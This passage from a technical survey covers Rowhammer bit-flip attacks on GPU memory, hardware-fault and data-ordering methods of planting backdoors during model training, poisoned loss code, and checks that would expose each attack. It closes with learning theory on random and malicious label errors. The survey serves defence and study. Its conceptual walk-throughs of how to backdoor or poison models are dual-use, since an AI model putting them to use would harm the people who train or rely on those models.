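- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

A final check bit in position 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole block even, so the stored block is 10000111. When a program reads the label, the controller counts the 1s again. If a single bit in positions 1 to 7 has flipped, the whole block has an odd count, and the numbers of the odd groups add up to the position of the flip.

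| Positions that flip | Label in memory | Groups with an odd count | Whole block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | None | Even | The program receives 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 and 4 | Odd | The controller flips position 5 back, and the program receives 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 1 and 2 | Even | The controller reports an error that it cannot correct |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | 4 | Odd | The controller flips position 4, and the program receives 4 |

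With two flips, the total is even, which rules out a single error, but several pairs of flips would give the same counts. With three flips, the counts are the same as for a single error in position 4, so the controller flips the bit in that position, records a successful repair and delivers the wrong label.

Real memory uses larger blocks. NVIDIA does not publish its error-correction method, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) inferred from experiments that NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The card repairs single flips without interrupting the program and adds them to a counter. After a double flip, it stops every running program and needs a reset.

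### Errors in ordinary use

Field tests can miss bit flips that ECC has already corrected. CERN's disk test, reported in 2007, found more double-bit errors than single-bit ones, even though a double error needs two flips close together. ECC had probably corrected most of the single flips before the test program could detect them.

NVIDIA's rules for replacing cards indicate how many errors it considers abnormal in accelerator memory. Memory chips are divided into banks, each with thousands of rows of cells, and each bank on the A6000 card has eight spare rows. After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. The card becomes eligible for replacement after a ninth such error in one bank, or 512 across the whole memory.

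### Rowhammer and its limits

To read data, a memory chip has to open the whole row that contains it. Opening a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. If a program opens the same row often enough before the next refresh, some of those cells lose so much charge that their bits flip. The program can cause this without writing to those cells or having permission to read them.

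Flipping bits this way has become easier as chips have changed. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, the fewest row openings that flipped a bit fell from 139,000 in tests of DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Many newer chips contain a defence called Target Row Refresh, which identifies rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers have found ways around it on several types of memory.

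Even so, Rowhammer gives an attacker much less control than write access does. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable. The location of these cells and the direction in which they flip vary from chip to chip, even within the same model, so an attacker has to study the target machine. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) also found large differences in vulnerability among 12 memory set-ups. Other vulnerable cells in the same row may flip along with the intended one. But on a given chip, the pattern becomes repeatable after enough hammering, so an attacker who has mapped the weak cells can predict what will change.

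The attacker also needs to run a program on the machine that holds the data. This is possible on shared cloud computers, but the requirement rules out most outsiders. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

### GPUHammer

Until 2025, researchers had carried out Rowhammer attacks only on the kinds of memory used by CPUs, although laboratory tests had also flipped bits in one kind of accelerator memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar then tested three NVIDIA cards, hammering four memory banks on each for 30 hours per bank. With ECC turned off, the A6000, which has GDDR6 graphics memory, produced eight flips, with at least one in every bank. Six went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The RTX 3080, a laptop card that also has GDDR6, and the A100, a server card with high-bandwidth memory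 (HBM), produced none.

The researchers used four of the eight flips against image-recognition models that shared the card with the attacking program. The models stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Two of the flips hit the top bit of a weight's exponent and cut the average accuracy of five models from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. The researchers moved the model around in memory so that the flip landed on different weights. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were usually enough.

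Both damaging flips changed a bit worth 64 in its byte from 0 to 1. The same flip in a stored training image would leave only a coloured speck, which is trivial compared with losing a whole model.

### Defences in 2026

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which would have corrected all eight flips. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers were renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

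GPUThor, a later attack from the same research group, made ECC a much weaker defence because it caused so many flips that two or three sometimes fell within the same 16 bytes. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The most vulnerable card, an A5000, had 378,000 per gigabyte, or about 0.004% of its bits.

The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000. They recorded 94 uncorrectable errors, roughly one an hour, and one silent error, in which three bits had flipped. The card treated the three flips as a single-bit error, flipped a fourth bit and let the program continue, as in the last row of the table above.

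A training run would usually crash after an uncorrectable error instead of learning from a damaged record. Programs already running on the card can keep reading the bad data for up to 10 milliseconds. The main processor cannot send the card new commands during that time, so the run would have little chance to save any weights the bad data had affected.

More seriously, Lin and colleagues took control of the host computer with ECC on, by altering the tables that determine which memory a program can use. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. Some computers have a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that restricts which parts of main memory a card can reach. The IOMMU blocked the versions of the attack that relied on detected errors, but the version that used the silent error still worked.

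The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l'attacco che aggira l'ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* reports that the company now recommends combining ECC with isolation. Some forms of isolation give each customer a whole card or separate memory channels, which keeps an attacker's program out of the banks that hold other customers' data. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, reminded its members that Rowhammer affects memory chips in general, whoever makes the card.

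Monitoring can also help, because a sudden rise in corrected errors may be a sign of hammering, although on the cards that GPUThor attacked, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger codes could correct more flips but would use more memory and reduce speed. Another defence, refresh management, gives the rows next to a busy one extra time to recover. Sims reports that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards include it, but that processors using DDR5 reportedly did not yet support it. *TFL* (2026) describes existing defences as partial and cites an attack called Phoenix that reliably flipped bits in DDR5.

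The findings are better for the HBM server cards that large training projects use. GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM cards it tested, on cards with GDDR6X or on newer cards with GDDR6. This does not prove that HBM is immune. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which an older version, HBM2, began to flip after about 20,000 openings, and recent HBM has built-in ECC that can hide single flips from researchers.

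### Attacks during training

Three papers examine how someone could use hardware faults during a model's training to plant a backdoor or something similar. All three assume that the training data is clean and stays clean.

Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), targeted feature maps, the intermediate results that an image model computes from each picture. To make the model classify pictures without cats as "cat", for example, the attacker flips bits in the feature maps of certain pictures labelled "cat" during training. The model gradually learns to associate the resulting pattern with the label. After training, the attacker searches for a small patch that produces a similar pattern when added to any picture.

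The researchers apparently simulated the flips, within limits based on real memory. They fine-tuned five image models on two standard datasets and altered one feature map in each batch of 64 pictures. A flip near the top of the exponent made training fail, while one near the bottom had too little effect to be learned. With a patch covering about 1% of the picture, the attack succeeded almost every time, and accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.6 percentage points on average. For one model, the attack still worked when the researchers altered only 10% of the batches. A similar patch made for an untampered model succeeded less than 25% of the time. However, the attack assumes that someone can flip bits in the right feature maps while pictures with the chosen label are passing through, which would be difficult on a real machine.

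*DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, used real Rowhammer flips in DDR3 and DDR4 memory to plant a backdoor in a model's weights during fine-tuning on an ordinary processor. Flips in a model's weights normally disappear when the owner reloads the model from disk. During training, however, the program keeps building on the altered weights and then saves the result, so the backdoor becomes permanent.

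The attacker in this study knows which public model the victim started from and has a small sample of similar data. The attacker fine-tunes copies of that model beforehand to find bits that are likely to keep their values during the victim's training. Further training could gradually erase the backdoor, so the attack can make new flips at several points. Across four kinds of image model and five datasets, it succeeded 97.8% of the time on average and reduced normal accuracy by 0.1%. It needed between 11 and 49 flips in total.

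In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) considered a different fault, in which the processor skips an instruction. Many models pass the output of each artificial neuron through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Skipping a particular instruction makes the function return zero for positive numbers too. During training, the attacker causes this fault for some images of a chosen class, so the model learns to associate the zeros with that class. Later, the attacker calculates an image that produces zeros at the same neurons without any fault.

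The researchers simulated this attack on a small network that recognised handwritten digits. They applied the fault to half of the training pictures of a chosen digit, and the attacker could then make the network read a picture based on an icon as that digit. Faulting 25 of the 128 neurons in one layer was enough for high success rates. Accuracy on real digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a normal model. The attack requires more access than the other two, because the attacker has to observe the training inputs and later recover some of the finished model's weights.

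In all three cases, a check of the stored dataset would find nothing wrong. Training again from the same files on an unaffected machine should produce a clean model, but it would not if an attacker had changed the records on disk.

### The search for an altered record

None of these experiments used bit flips to change a training record. A search of preprints found no experiment that did, only six papers about model weights and one general guide, but a single search is not enough to show that nobody has done it.

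The closest result is *BridgeHammer*, in which Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) flipped bits in a model file held in the page cache. The computer's main processor and built-in graphics processor shared the same memory, so the graphics processor used the altered weights. In six tests with three image models, the resulting backdoor worked 88.9% of the time on average, and the models classified 86.3% of normal pictures correctly.

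Dataset shards also pass through the page cache, so the same kind of attack could in principle change a record in memory without changing the copy on disk. But the attacker in *BridgeHammer* can pause the victim's program at chosen moments. On Linux, a program can normally do this only if it runs under the same user account or with administrator rights. Someone with that access could often edit the dataset files directly.

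### Training records as a target

No experiment shows how useful training records would be to an attacker who can flip bits. The following argument is an inference from measurements in other settings.

Changing text to say something specific requires many exact flips. In the usual encoding of English text, turning "cat" into "dog" takes nine, of which six change a 0 to a 1 and three change a 1 to a 0. Suppose one cell in 2,000 is vulnerable and half of those cells flip in each direction. The chance that a given cell can make a particular change is then one in 4,000. If the cells are independent, the chance that all nine positions are suitable is

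(1/4,000)⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³.

An attacker who could try every position in a terabyte of memory would still have a negligible chance of finding a suitable one. Real flips cluster to some extent, but changing a whole sentence would take about a hundred of them. The attacker also could not easily collect the flips one at a time by moving the text around in memory, because the operating system would often fetch a clean copy from disk.

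Tokenised text is easier to change, but an attacker has little control over the result. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token number uses 17 bits, so a single flip can replace a token with any of only 17 others. These will rarely include the word the attacker wants. Compressed text is even harder to control, since a flip may make the rest of the block unreadable.

Each training record also has little influence on the finished model. A weight can affect every prediction. This is why a single flip could ruin the models in GPUHammer and a few dozen could plant a backdoor in DeepVenom. The data-poisoning attacks that Esfandiari and colleagues cite changed about a thousand records in a million. Even at one flip per record, making those changes would take at least 20 times as many flips as DeepVenom needed.

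Class labels are a better target, because one flip can turn a 3 into a 7. They are also small and often stored together, and a million one-byte labels take up about a megabyte. Unlike weights, labels do not change during training, and if the dataset is public, the attacker knows the value of every bit in advance. A label altered in the page cache could affect every later epoch.

But the attacker still cannot choose which cells are vulnerable. Suppose the aim is to relabel 1,000 ambulances as taxis, and the two class numbers differ by one bit. Only that bit matters in each label, so 1,000 particular bits would have to flip. At one chance in 4,000 for each, the expected number of successful changes is

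1,000 × 1/4,000 = 0.25.

Bit flips at a random place in memory would usually change none of the labels. An attacker who found an area unusually prone to flips might change a few. Other flips in the labels could create class numbers that don't exist, and the training program would usually stop when it reached one.

Changing a few labels might still be useful if the attack needed very few false records. To change more, the attacker would do better to use the flips to take over the computer, as in GPUThor. If the attacker then had write access to the label file, an ordinary program could relabel all 1,000 ambulances at once.

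## Attacks on the data loader and on the order of records

An attacker who controls the data loader can corrupt training without editing the label file, because the loader determines which records the model receives and when. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) ruined some image models and planted backdoors in others by changing only the order in which training used the records.

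### Why order matters

Most models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a small step after each batch. The usual theory assumes that the program draws its batches at random. A single batch may then push the weights the wrong way, but on average the batches push them the same way as the whole dataset would. Shumailov and colleagues point out that people rarely test or enforce this randomness.

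A model with one weight shows what can go wrong. Suppose the dataset contains the numbers 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the model should learn their average, 5. Each update uses one number and moves the weight halfway towards it. If the weight starts at 5, the order 0, 0, 10, 10 gives

5 → 2.5 → 1.25 → 5.63 → 7.81,

while the order 10, 10, 0, 0 ends at 2.19, although both use every number once. If each update moves the weight only a tenth of the way, the two orders end at 5.18 and 4.82, so a low learning rate leaves an attacker much less to exploit.

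For N batches and a learning rate η, the weights at the end of an epoch are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ,

where θ₁ is the starting weights, gⱼ is the gradient of batch j, and Hⱼ is how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with those that came before it, so it depends on the order. In the example with the smaller steps, the gradients are 5, 5, −5 and −5 and H is 1. The first sum is 0 and the second is 20, which gives 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 5.2, close to the true 5.18.

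### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

In reordering, the attacker keeps each batch intact but changes the order of the batches. In reshuffling, the attacker moves records between batches but still uses each record once per epoch. In replacing, the attacker repeats some records and leaves others out.

Calculating the most harmful order exactly would take too much computation, so Shumailov and colleagues ranked records or batches by their loss, since a high loss usually comes with a large gradient. They tried four orders: from low loss to high, from high to low, alternating between the two extremes and moving inwards, and starting in the middle and moving outwards.

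The attacker's code runs between storage and the model, for example in the operating system, the storage manager or the part of the loader that prefetches records. In the black-box version, the code passes on every batch unchanged during the first epoch, but keeps a copy and uses it to train a small surrogate model. In later epochs, it uses the surrogate's losses to decide the order of the data. A white-box attacker can compute the real model's losses instead. Although the black-box attack requires little knowledge, it needs considerable computing power because the code has to train a second model without anyone noticing the extra work.

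### Effects on accuracy

Shumailov and colleagues tested black-box attacks on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on AG News, a dataset of news texts. The image models were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the surrogates were weaker models. The table gives the best test accuracy with 32 records per batch, with ranges covering the four orders.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
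|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, with the first epoch's batches reused | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Reordering, with new batches each epoch | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
| Reshuffling, with the first epoch's data reused | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |
| Reshuffling, with new data each epoch | 11–35% | 57–62% | 50–89% |

Reshuffling was by far the more harmful attack. The image models often did best in the first epoch, when the attacker was only collecting data, and then fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by 1 to 3 percentage points for images and up to 15 for text.

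Reordering did little harm when the attacker worked with new batches each epoch. When the attacker kept reusing the first epoch's batches, the model received the same random crops of each picture in every epoch. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on its training data rose above 99% while its test accuracy fell to about 79%, which suggests that it had memorised the pictures. Repetition may therefore explain much of the damage that the paper attributes to order. The comparison does not include a run with the same fixed batches in random order, which would have separated the two effects.

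There is also a mathematical reason why reshuffling has a larger effect than reordering. Sorting has a large effect only if the gradients differ a lot from batch to batch. In a random batch of 32 records, most of the differences between records cancel out, so the spread between batches is about √32, or 5.7, times smaller than between single records. Reshuffling groups records with similar losses, so the batches stay very different from each other.

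Even a model with two parameters is vulnerable to reordering of its training data. When Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy points, one point at a time in order of error, the parameters swung around the right values without settling. With four points per batch, the swings shrank and the parameters converged.

Reordering the data in a single epoch can have lasting effects. In one experiment, the attacker changed the order only in epoch 10 of 100. Sorting the batches from low loss to high lowered the model's final accuracy by about 3%, and batches that each contained a single class did the most damage. A loader could produce such single-class batches by accident if the stored dataset was sorted by class and the shuffling step failed.

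### Backdoors from clean records

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing which clean records to put in a batch. The program updates the weights using the batch's average gradient, so two batches with the same average have the same effect. Suppose a model has two weights, and a picture with a trigger and a false label would produce the gradient (3, −1). Two clean records with the gradients (5, 1) and (1, −3) also average (3, −1), so training on them changes the weights exactly as the poisoned picture would.

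An exact match is unrealistic for a real model, which has millions of weights. Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches of clean records and used the one whose gradient was closest to that of a poisoned batch. They tested this on VGG16, another image model, with CIFAR-10 and two triggers: a flag-like pattern over the whole picture, and nine white lines across the top. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label to test pictures with the trigger.

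| Training | 32 per batch | 64 per batch | 128 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Records altered to include the trigger | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Clean records, flag, white-box | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Clean records, flag, black-box | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| Clean records, white lines, white-box | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Clean records, white lines, black-box | 18% | 17% | 16% |

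Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five chosen batches, but the results depended heavily on the trigger and the target label. An attacker who can alter records gets a much more reliable backdoor. The flag is also far more conspicuous than the small magenta square in Esfandiari and colleagues' example.

The same method worked better when the target was a single image. After ten epochs of normal training, the researchers used chosen batches to make a model misclassify that image. Three of the four models did so within about ten batches, and the fourth needed about 50. For text, they used a trigger of 50 commas. With 32 records per batch, the trigger worked 69% of the time for the white-box attacker and 58% for the black-box attacker, but with 128 records per batch it hardly worked.

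### Later tests and limits

Later results are mixed on how much an attacker can achieve through order alone. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for an opening sequence of records that would harm a simple network trained on handwritten digits. Their white-box attacker chose records that pushed one layer's weights down, because the network's neurons can stop learning if their inputs stay negative. Putting 100 chosen images, out of 60,000, at the start of training lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%.

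The effect was small and took about 25 million updates to produce, because the attacker chose each of the 100 images by trying every unused image in a pool of 5,000 and retraining on the whole opening sequence each time. The result also comes from a single run. When Li and colleagues instead added 200 artificial images with the same label, they did about ten times as much damage to this network as the bad order had, with accuracy falling to 86–88% in most tests even though the program shuffled the data.

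An attacker is also unlikely to be able to make training end at a particular set of weights by reordering the data, according to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The simpler attack of slowing training down has some theoretical support. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses an attacker who chooses the order in problems where one set of variables minimises a quantity that another maximises. In this analysis, the attacker's ordering slows training, but the error still shrinks roughly as 1/K² after K epochs.

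None of these experiments involved a large language model. Such models often train on most of their text only once, so the black-box attacker would have no second epoch in which to use what the surrogate learned. The attacker would have to rank the records beforehand or reorder them in small groups as they arrived.

### Records altered only while training reads them

A tampered loader can also change the records themselves. For example, it can add a trigger and a false label in memory while leaving the stored files unchanged.

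Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include this case in what they call an asset-centric threat model. The method starts with the things worth protecting, such as the dataset, the model's weights and its inputs, whereas security teams often start with a known attack and check whether it could succeed against their product. For each weakness in the system, a team using the method records what an attacker could do to each asset, then looks up which attacks this makes possible. To carry out a backdoor attack, for example, an attacker must at least be able to add records to the training data and put the trigger in the finished model's inputs. An engineer who knows nothing about backdoors can still note that a certain library could alter every batch, and then learn of the danger from the lookup.

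The method also shows why the loader is an attractive target. Someone who edits stored records has to keep the changes inconspicuous, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary for changes made during augmentation, the step that randomly crops or distorts pictures. Projects seldom save or review augmented data, since saving it would mean storing a new copy of the dataset every epoch.

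A rough calculation supports this. ImageNet, a standard image dataset, has 1,281,167 training pictures. At 150,528 bytes each, the augmented pictures would take up 193 gigabytes for one epoch and about 17 terabytes for 90. But a project could instead keep a 32-byte hash of each delivered picture, using only 3.7 gigabytes for all 90 epochs. The argument is also weaker for text, because loaders often deliver stored tokens without random changes, and anyone can compare those directly with the shards.

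### Poisoned training code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack on a later step, the code that computes the loss. The attacker contributes code to a library that other people use for training. The attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the training records, the running program or the finished model.

The altered code computes the normal loss on a normal batch. It then copies the records, adds the trigger and false labels to the copies, computes a second loss on them, and returns a weighted sum of the two losses. The attacker cannot know the right weights in advance, so the code calculates them during training by finding those that give the smallest combined gradient. For example, if the normal gradient is (4, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 2), the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The larger gradient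 gets the smaller weight, which keeps either task from dominating the other.

In tests on ImageNet, a nine-pixel pattern made the model answer "hen" 99% of the time, while its accuracy on normal pictures stayed at 65.3%. In a fine-tuned model, one altered pixel worked just as well, and normal accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%. Another model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, had the name of the director Ed Wood as its trigger and rated 98% of reviews containing the name as positive. The attacker did not have to alter these reviews because the name was already in them.

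Tampered loss code has an advantage over a tampered loader because it can use the model's current gradients. On a model that reads two-digit numbers, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack on the loss code gave better results than putting any fixed share of poisoned records into each batch, as an ordinary tampered loader would.

The extra calculations take time and memory, but few users know how much their training should need. To reduce the overhead, the attack code can run only when the model is almost trained, or only on some batches. Reviewing the code could reveal the attack, but the tests in three popular training libraries that the researchers examined checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

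A stronger proposed check uses the computational graph, the record of operations that connects the model's inputs to its loss. An expert approves and signs the normal graph, and the program compares the actual graph with it at every step. The second loss requires an extra pass through the model, which changes the graph. A tampered loader would escape this check, because the model performs the same operations on a false picture as on a real one.

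### What would expose each attack

A program normally shuffles records with a random seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. If a project logs both the seed and the order in which the records arrived, someone can regenerate the intended order and compare the two. The arrival order is needed because an attacker may rearrange the records after the shuffle. An attacker who can choose the seed could also try many and keep the most harmful one, so the seed should come from a source that the loader cannot influence. Shumailov and colleagues likewise call on developers to show where their randomness comes from.

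The table shows what three checks would reveal. These are inferences from how the attacks work, not test results.

| Attack | Delivered records compared with the stored files | Delivered order compared with the order from the seed | Delivered batches replayed with trusted training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering or reshuffling | Match | Different | Same weights |
| Clean records chosen to imitate poison | Match | Different | Same weights |
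| Loader that alters records | Different | Match | Same weights |
| Poisoned loss code | Match | Match | Different weights |

To find records altered by an attack on the loader, an investigator has to load them again from the stored files with a trusted loader and compare the hashes of the two versions. Replaying the delivered batches does not expose the attack, because they already contain the damage. If training used random crops, the trusted loader needs the same seed to make the same crops, or every hash will differ.

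Code separate from the loader should hash each batch for the log just before the model uses it, because a tampered loader could record the hashes of the original pictures while delivering altered ones.

Simpler checks can catch the cruder attacks. Counting how often each record appears in an epoch reveals replacement, but not reordering or reshuffling. With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 32 records has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of containing only one class, so a monitor could safely stop training when it finds such a batch. Batches that imitate poisoned ones are hard to recognise this way, because each is one of 300 ordinary random draws.

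Exact replay is often difficult because small differences in hardware and software can change the weights. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more tolerant method for customers who rent training from cloud companies. The customer repeats short stretches of training on several companies' servers and looks for results that differ unusually from the rest. In a test where half of the companies planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones.

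The attacks in that test put triggers into the training data. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker could also plant a backdoor by reordering clean records. The method assumes that some servers are honest and that the malicious ones don't cooperate. If every company installed the same tampered loader, their results could all contain the backdoor and still agree.

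## What learning theory says about random and chosen errors

Someone who tampers with a data loader can choose which records the model receives, while a fault involves no such choice. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how much this difference matters. They defined exact models of random and chosen errors and worked out how accurate a learning program can become under each. Most of the results concern yes-or-no classification, so they apply only indirectly to large neural networks.

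### Learning from correct examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn a rule from examples. A learning program receives random examples with correct labels and must find a rule that is "probably approximately correct". Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate this with a customs official who searches some travellers thoroughly and then forms a rule for spotting smugglers by their appearance. The official accepts a rule that misjudges at most 20% of travellers (ε = 0.2), and a 2% chance (δ = 0.02) that the training period produces a worse rule.

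If there are N possible rules, one of them is right and every label is correct, the official needs (1/ε) × ln(N/δ) examples. For 1,000 rules that is about 54 travellers. A rule with an error above 20% is right about each traveller less than 80% of the time, so it will almost certainly be wrong about at least one of the 54. The official can therefore pick any rule that fits them all. But one false label can make this method fail, because there may then be no rule that fits every example.

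### Random label noise

In Angluin and Laird's model, each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half, and the examples are otherwise intact. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels instead of looking for one that fits them all.

The right rule disagrees with a noisy label only when the label has flipped, so its disagreement rate is η. A rule that is wrong about a share d of the examples has a disagreement rate of

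d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If 10% of labels flip, the right rule disagrees with 10% of them and a rule with an error of 20% disagrees with 26%. If 40% flip, the rates are 40% and 44%. The gap has shrunk from 16 points to 4, but a larger sample can still measure it. A gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples to detect, so the sample grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Angluin and Laird's argument gives a sufficient sample of

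2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ).

The table applies this to the customs official.

| Labels that flip | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Travellers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 576 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
| 25% | 4 | 2,300 |
| 40% | 25 | 14,400 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 1.4 million |

The formula overestimates how many travellers are needed, since 54 are enough when no labels flip. Laird found a better formula that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

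The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate, η. The right rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is a good estimate of η. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, even for some very simple kinds of rule, although they found a fast method for one important class.

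The result also depends on every label being equally likely to be flipped. Suppose every picture in a dataset shows a stop sign, and 10% were taken at night. A fault flips 60% of the night labels and none of the others, so the right rule, "always a stop sign", disagrees with 6% of all labels. The rule "a stop sign only by day" disagrees with 4%, so the learner will choose it, and more data will only make this error more certain. Angluin and Laird give a similar example in which the average noise is 49.2%.

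Errors in the examples are a different problem from errors in the labels. Angluin and Laird note that a noisy transmission line can turn one example into another, so the learner no longer sees the true mix of examples. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon proved in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (2001) that random noise in the inputs can make some classes of rules unlearnable. Rules that depend on every bit are especially fragile. If the label depends on whether a 1,000-bit record contains an even number of 1s, then after a single flip the label no longer matches the record. Few useful rules are this sensitive; a photograph with one wrong pixel, for example, still shows the same object.

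### Malicious errors

In 1985 Valiant proposed a model of malicious errors. With probability η, an adversary supplies any example with any label; otherwise the example is genuine. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, how common each kind of example is, and what the learner has worked out so far.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) wanted their error model to cover accidents as well as sabotage. They argued that hardware errors may be rare but can corrupt data unpredictably, so assuming that they follow a convenient pattern is hard to justify. A learner that can handle the worst possible errors at a given rate can also handle any errors a fault produces at that rate.

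They proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if

η < ε/(1 + ε),

however much data it has. An error below 10% requires fewer than 9.1% bad examples, and an error below 1% requires fewer than 0.99%. The theorem applies if the class contains two rules that overlap in a certain way. There must be one example that both rules accept, one that both reject, and one that each rule accepts and the other rejects. Every class that Kearns and Li studied meets this condition.

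In the proof, the adversary makes two different rules produce identical data. Kearns and Li let the learner request positive and negative examples separately, but a simplified version with a single stream of examples shows the idea. Suppose a model must sort vehicle pictures into "emergency" and "ordinary". Tow trucks are emergency vehicles under rule A and ordinary vehicles under rule B. The rules are otherwise identical, and tow trucks make up 10% of the genuine pictures. The adversary supplies 100 of the 1,100 pictures, all of them tow trucks with the wrong label.

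| Pictures | If rule A is right | If rule B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine tow trucks | 100 "emergency" | 100 "ordinary" |
| The adversary's tow trucks | 100 "ordinary" | 100 "emergency" |
| Other vehicles | 900, correctly labelled | 900, correctly labelled |
| Tow trucks that the learner receives | 100 of each label | 100 of each label |

The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whichever label it chooses for tow trucks, it will be wrong about 10% of vehicles under one of the two rules. Collecting ten times as many pictures doesn't help, because the number of false examples also grows tenfold. Genuine tow trucks make up (1 − η)ε of the data and false ones make up η, so the two are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary allowed more errors than this can use the extra ones to send genuine examples.

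Even below the limit, the learner may need a lot of data. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1999) showed that if the error rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is by the largest number of examples its rules can label in every possible way. Close to the limit, the first term dominates, so halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

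The limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies only to learners that always give the same answer to the same input. Kearns and Li were wrong to write that their results also hold for learners that answer partly at random. A learner that calls each tow truck "emergency" or "ordinary" on a coin flip will be wrong about half of them under either rule, so its error is 5% instead of 10%. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner can always get close to this halved error with a reasonable amount of data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had achieved this only with samples larger than the number of possible examples.

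The statistician Peter Huber proposed a related model in 1964, two decades before Valiant. In Huber's contamination model, each number in a sample comes from the true source with probability 1 − η and from some other source with probability η. The other source can be anything but is fixed before sampling begins. A malicious adversary, by contrast, can look at the examples so far before choosing the next bad one.

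### Nasty noise

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gave the adversary more power. The adversary sees the whole clean sample, then replaces examples of their choice with false ones. The number of replacements varies as if the adversary flipped a biased coin for each example. With a million examples and a rate of 0.1%, it would usually be between about 940 and 1,060.

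This adversary can do about twice as much damage. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures show tow trucks and the adversary may change 10% of the data. The adversary relabels 100 of the tow trucks, which leaves 100 with each label. The learner again cannot tell rule A from rule B, but now it may be wrong about 20% of vehicles. If 10% of labels had flipped at random, about 180 of the 200 tow trucks would have kept the right label, so the learner could use the majority label.

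Editing a record does more harm than adding one because it removes correct evidence as well as adding false evidence. If a learner always gives the same answer to the same input, no method can guarantee an error below 2η, where η is the fraction of records corrupted. Bshouty and his co-authors showed that, with enough data, any error above 2η can be achieved for any class with a finite VC dimension.

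Blanc found that random answers help here too, reducing the limit to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows how common each kind of example is. The learner can get this information from a large enough set of clean, unlabelled examples. A project that keeps a trusted copy of its images but doubts the labelled version could in principle benefit from this.

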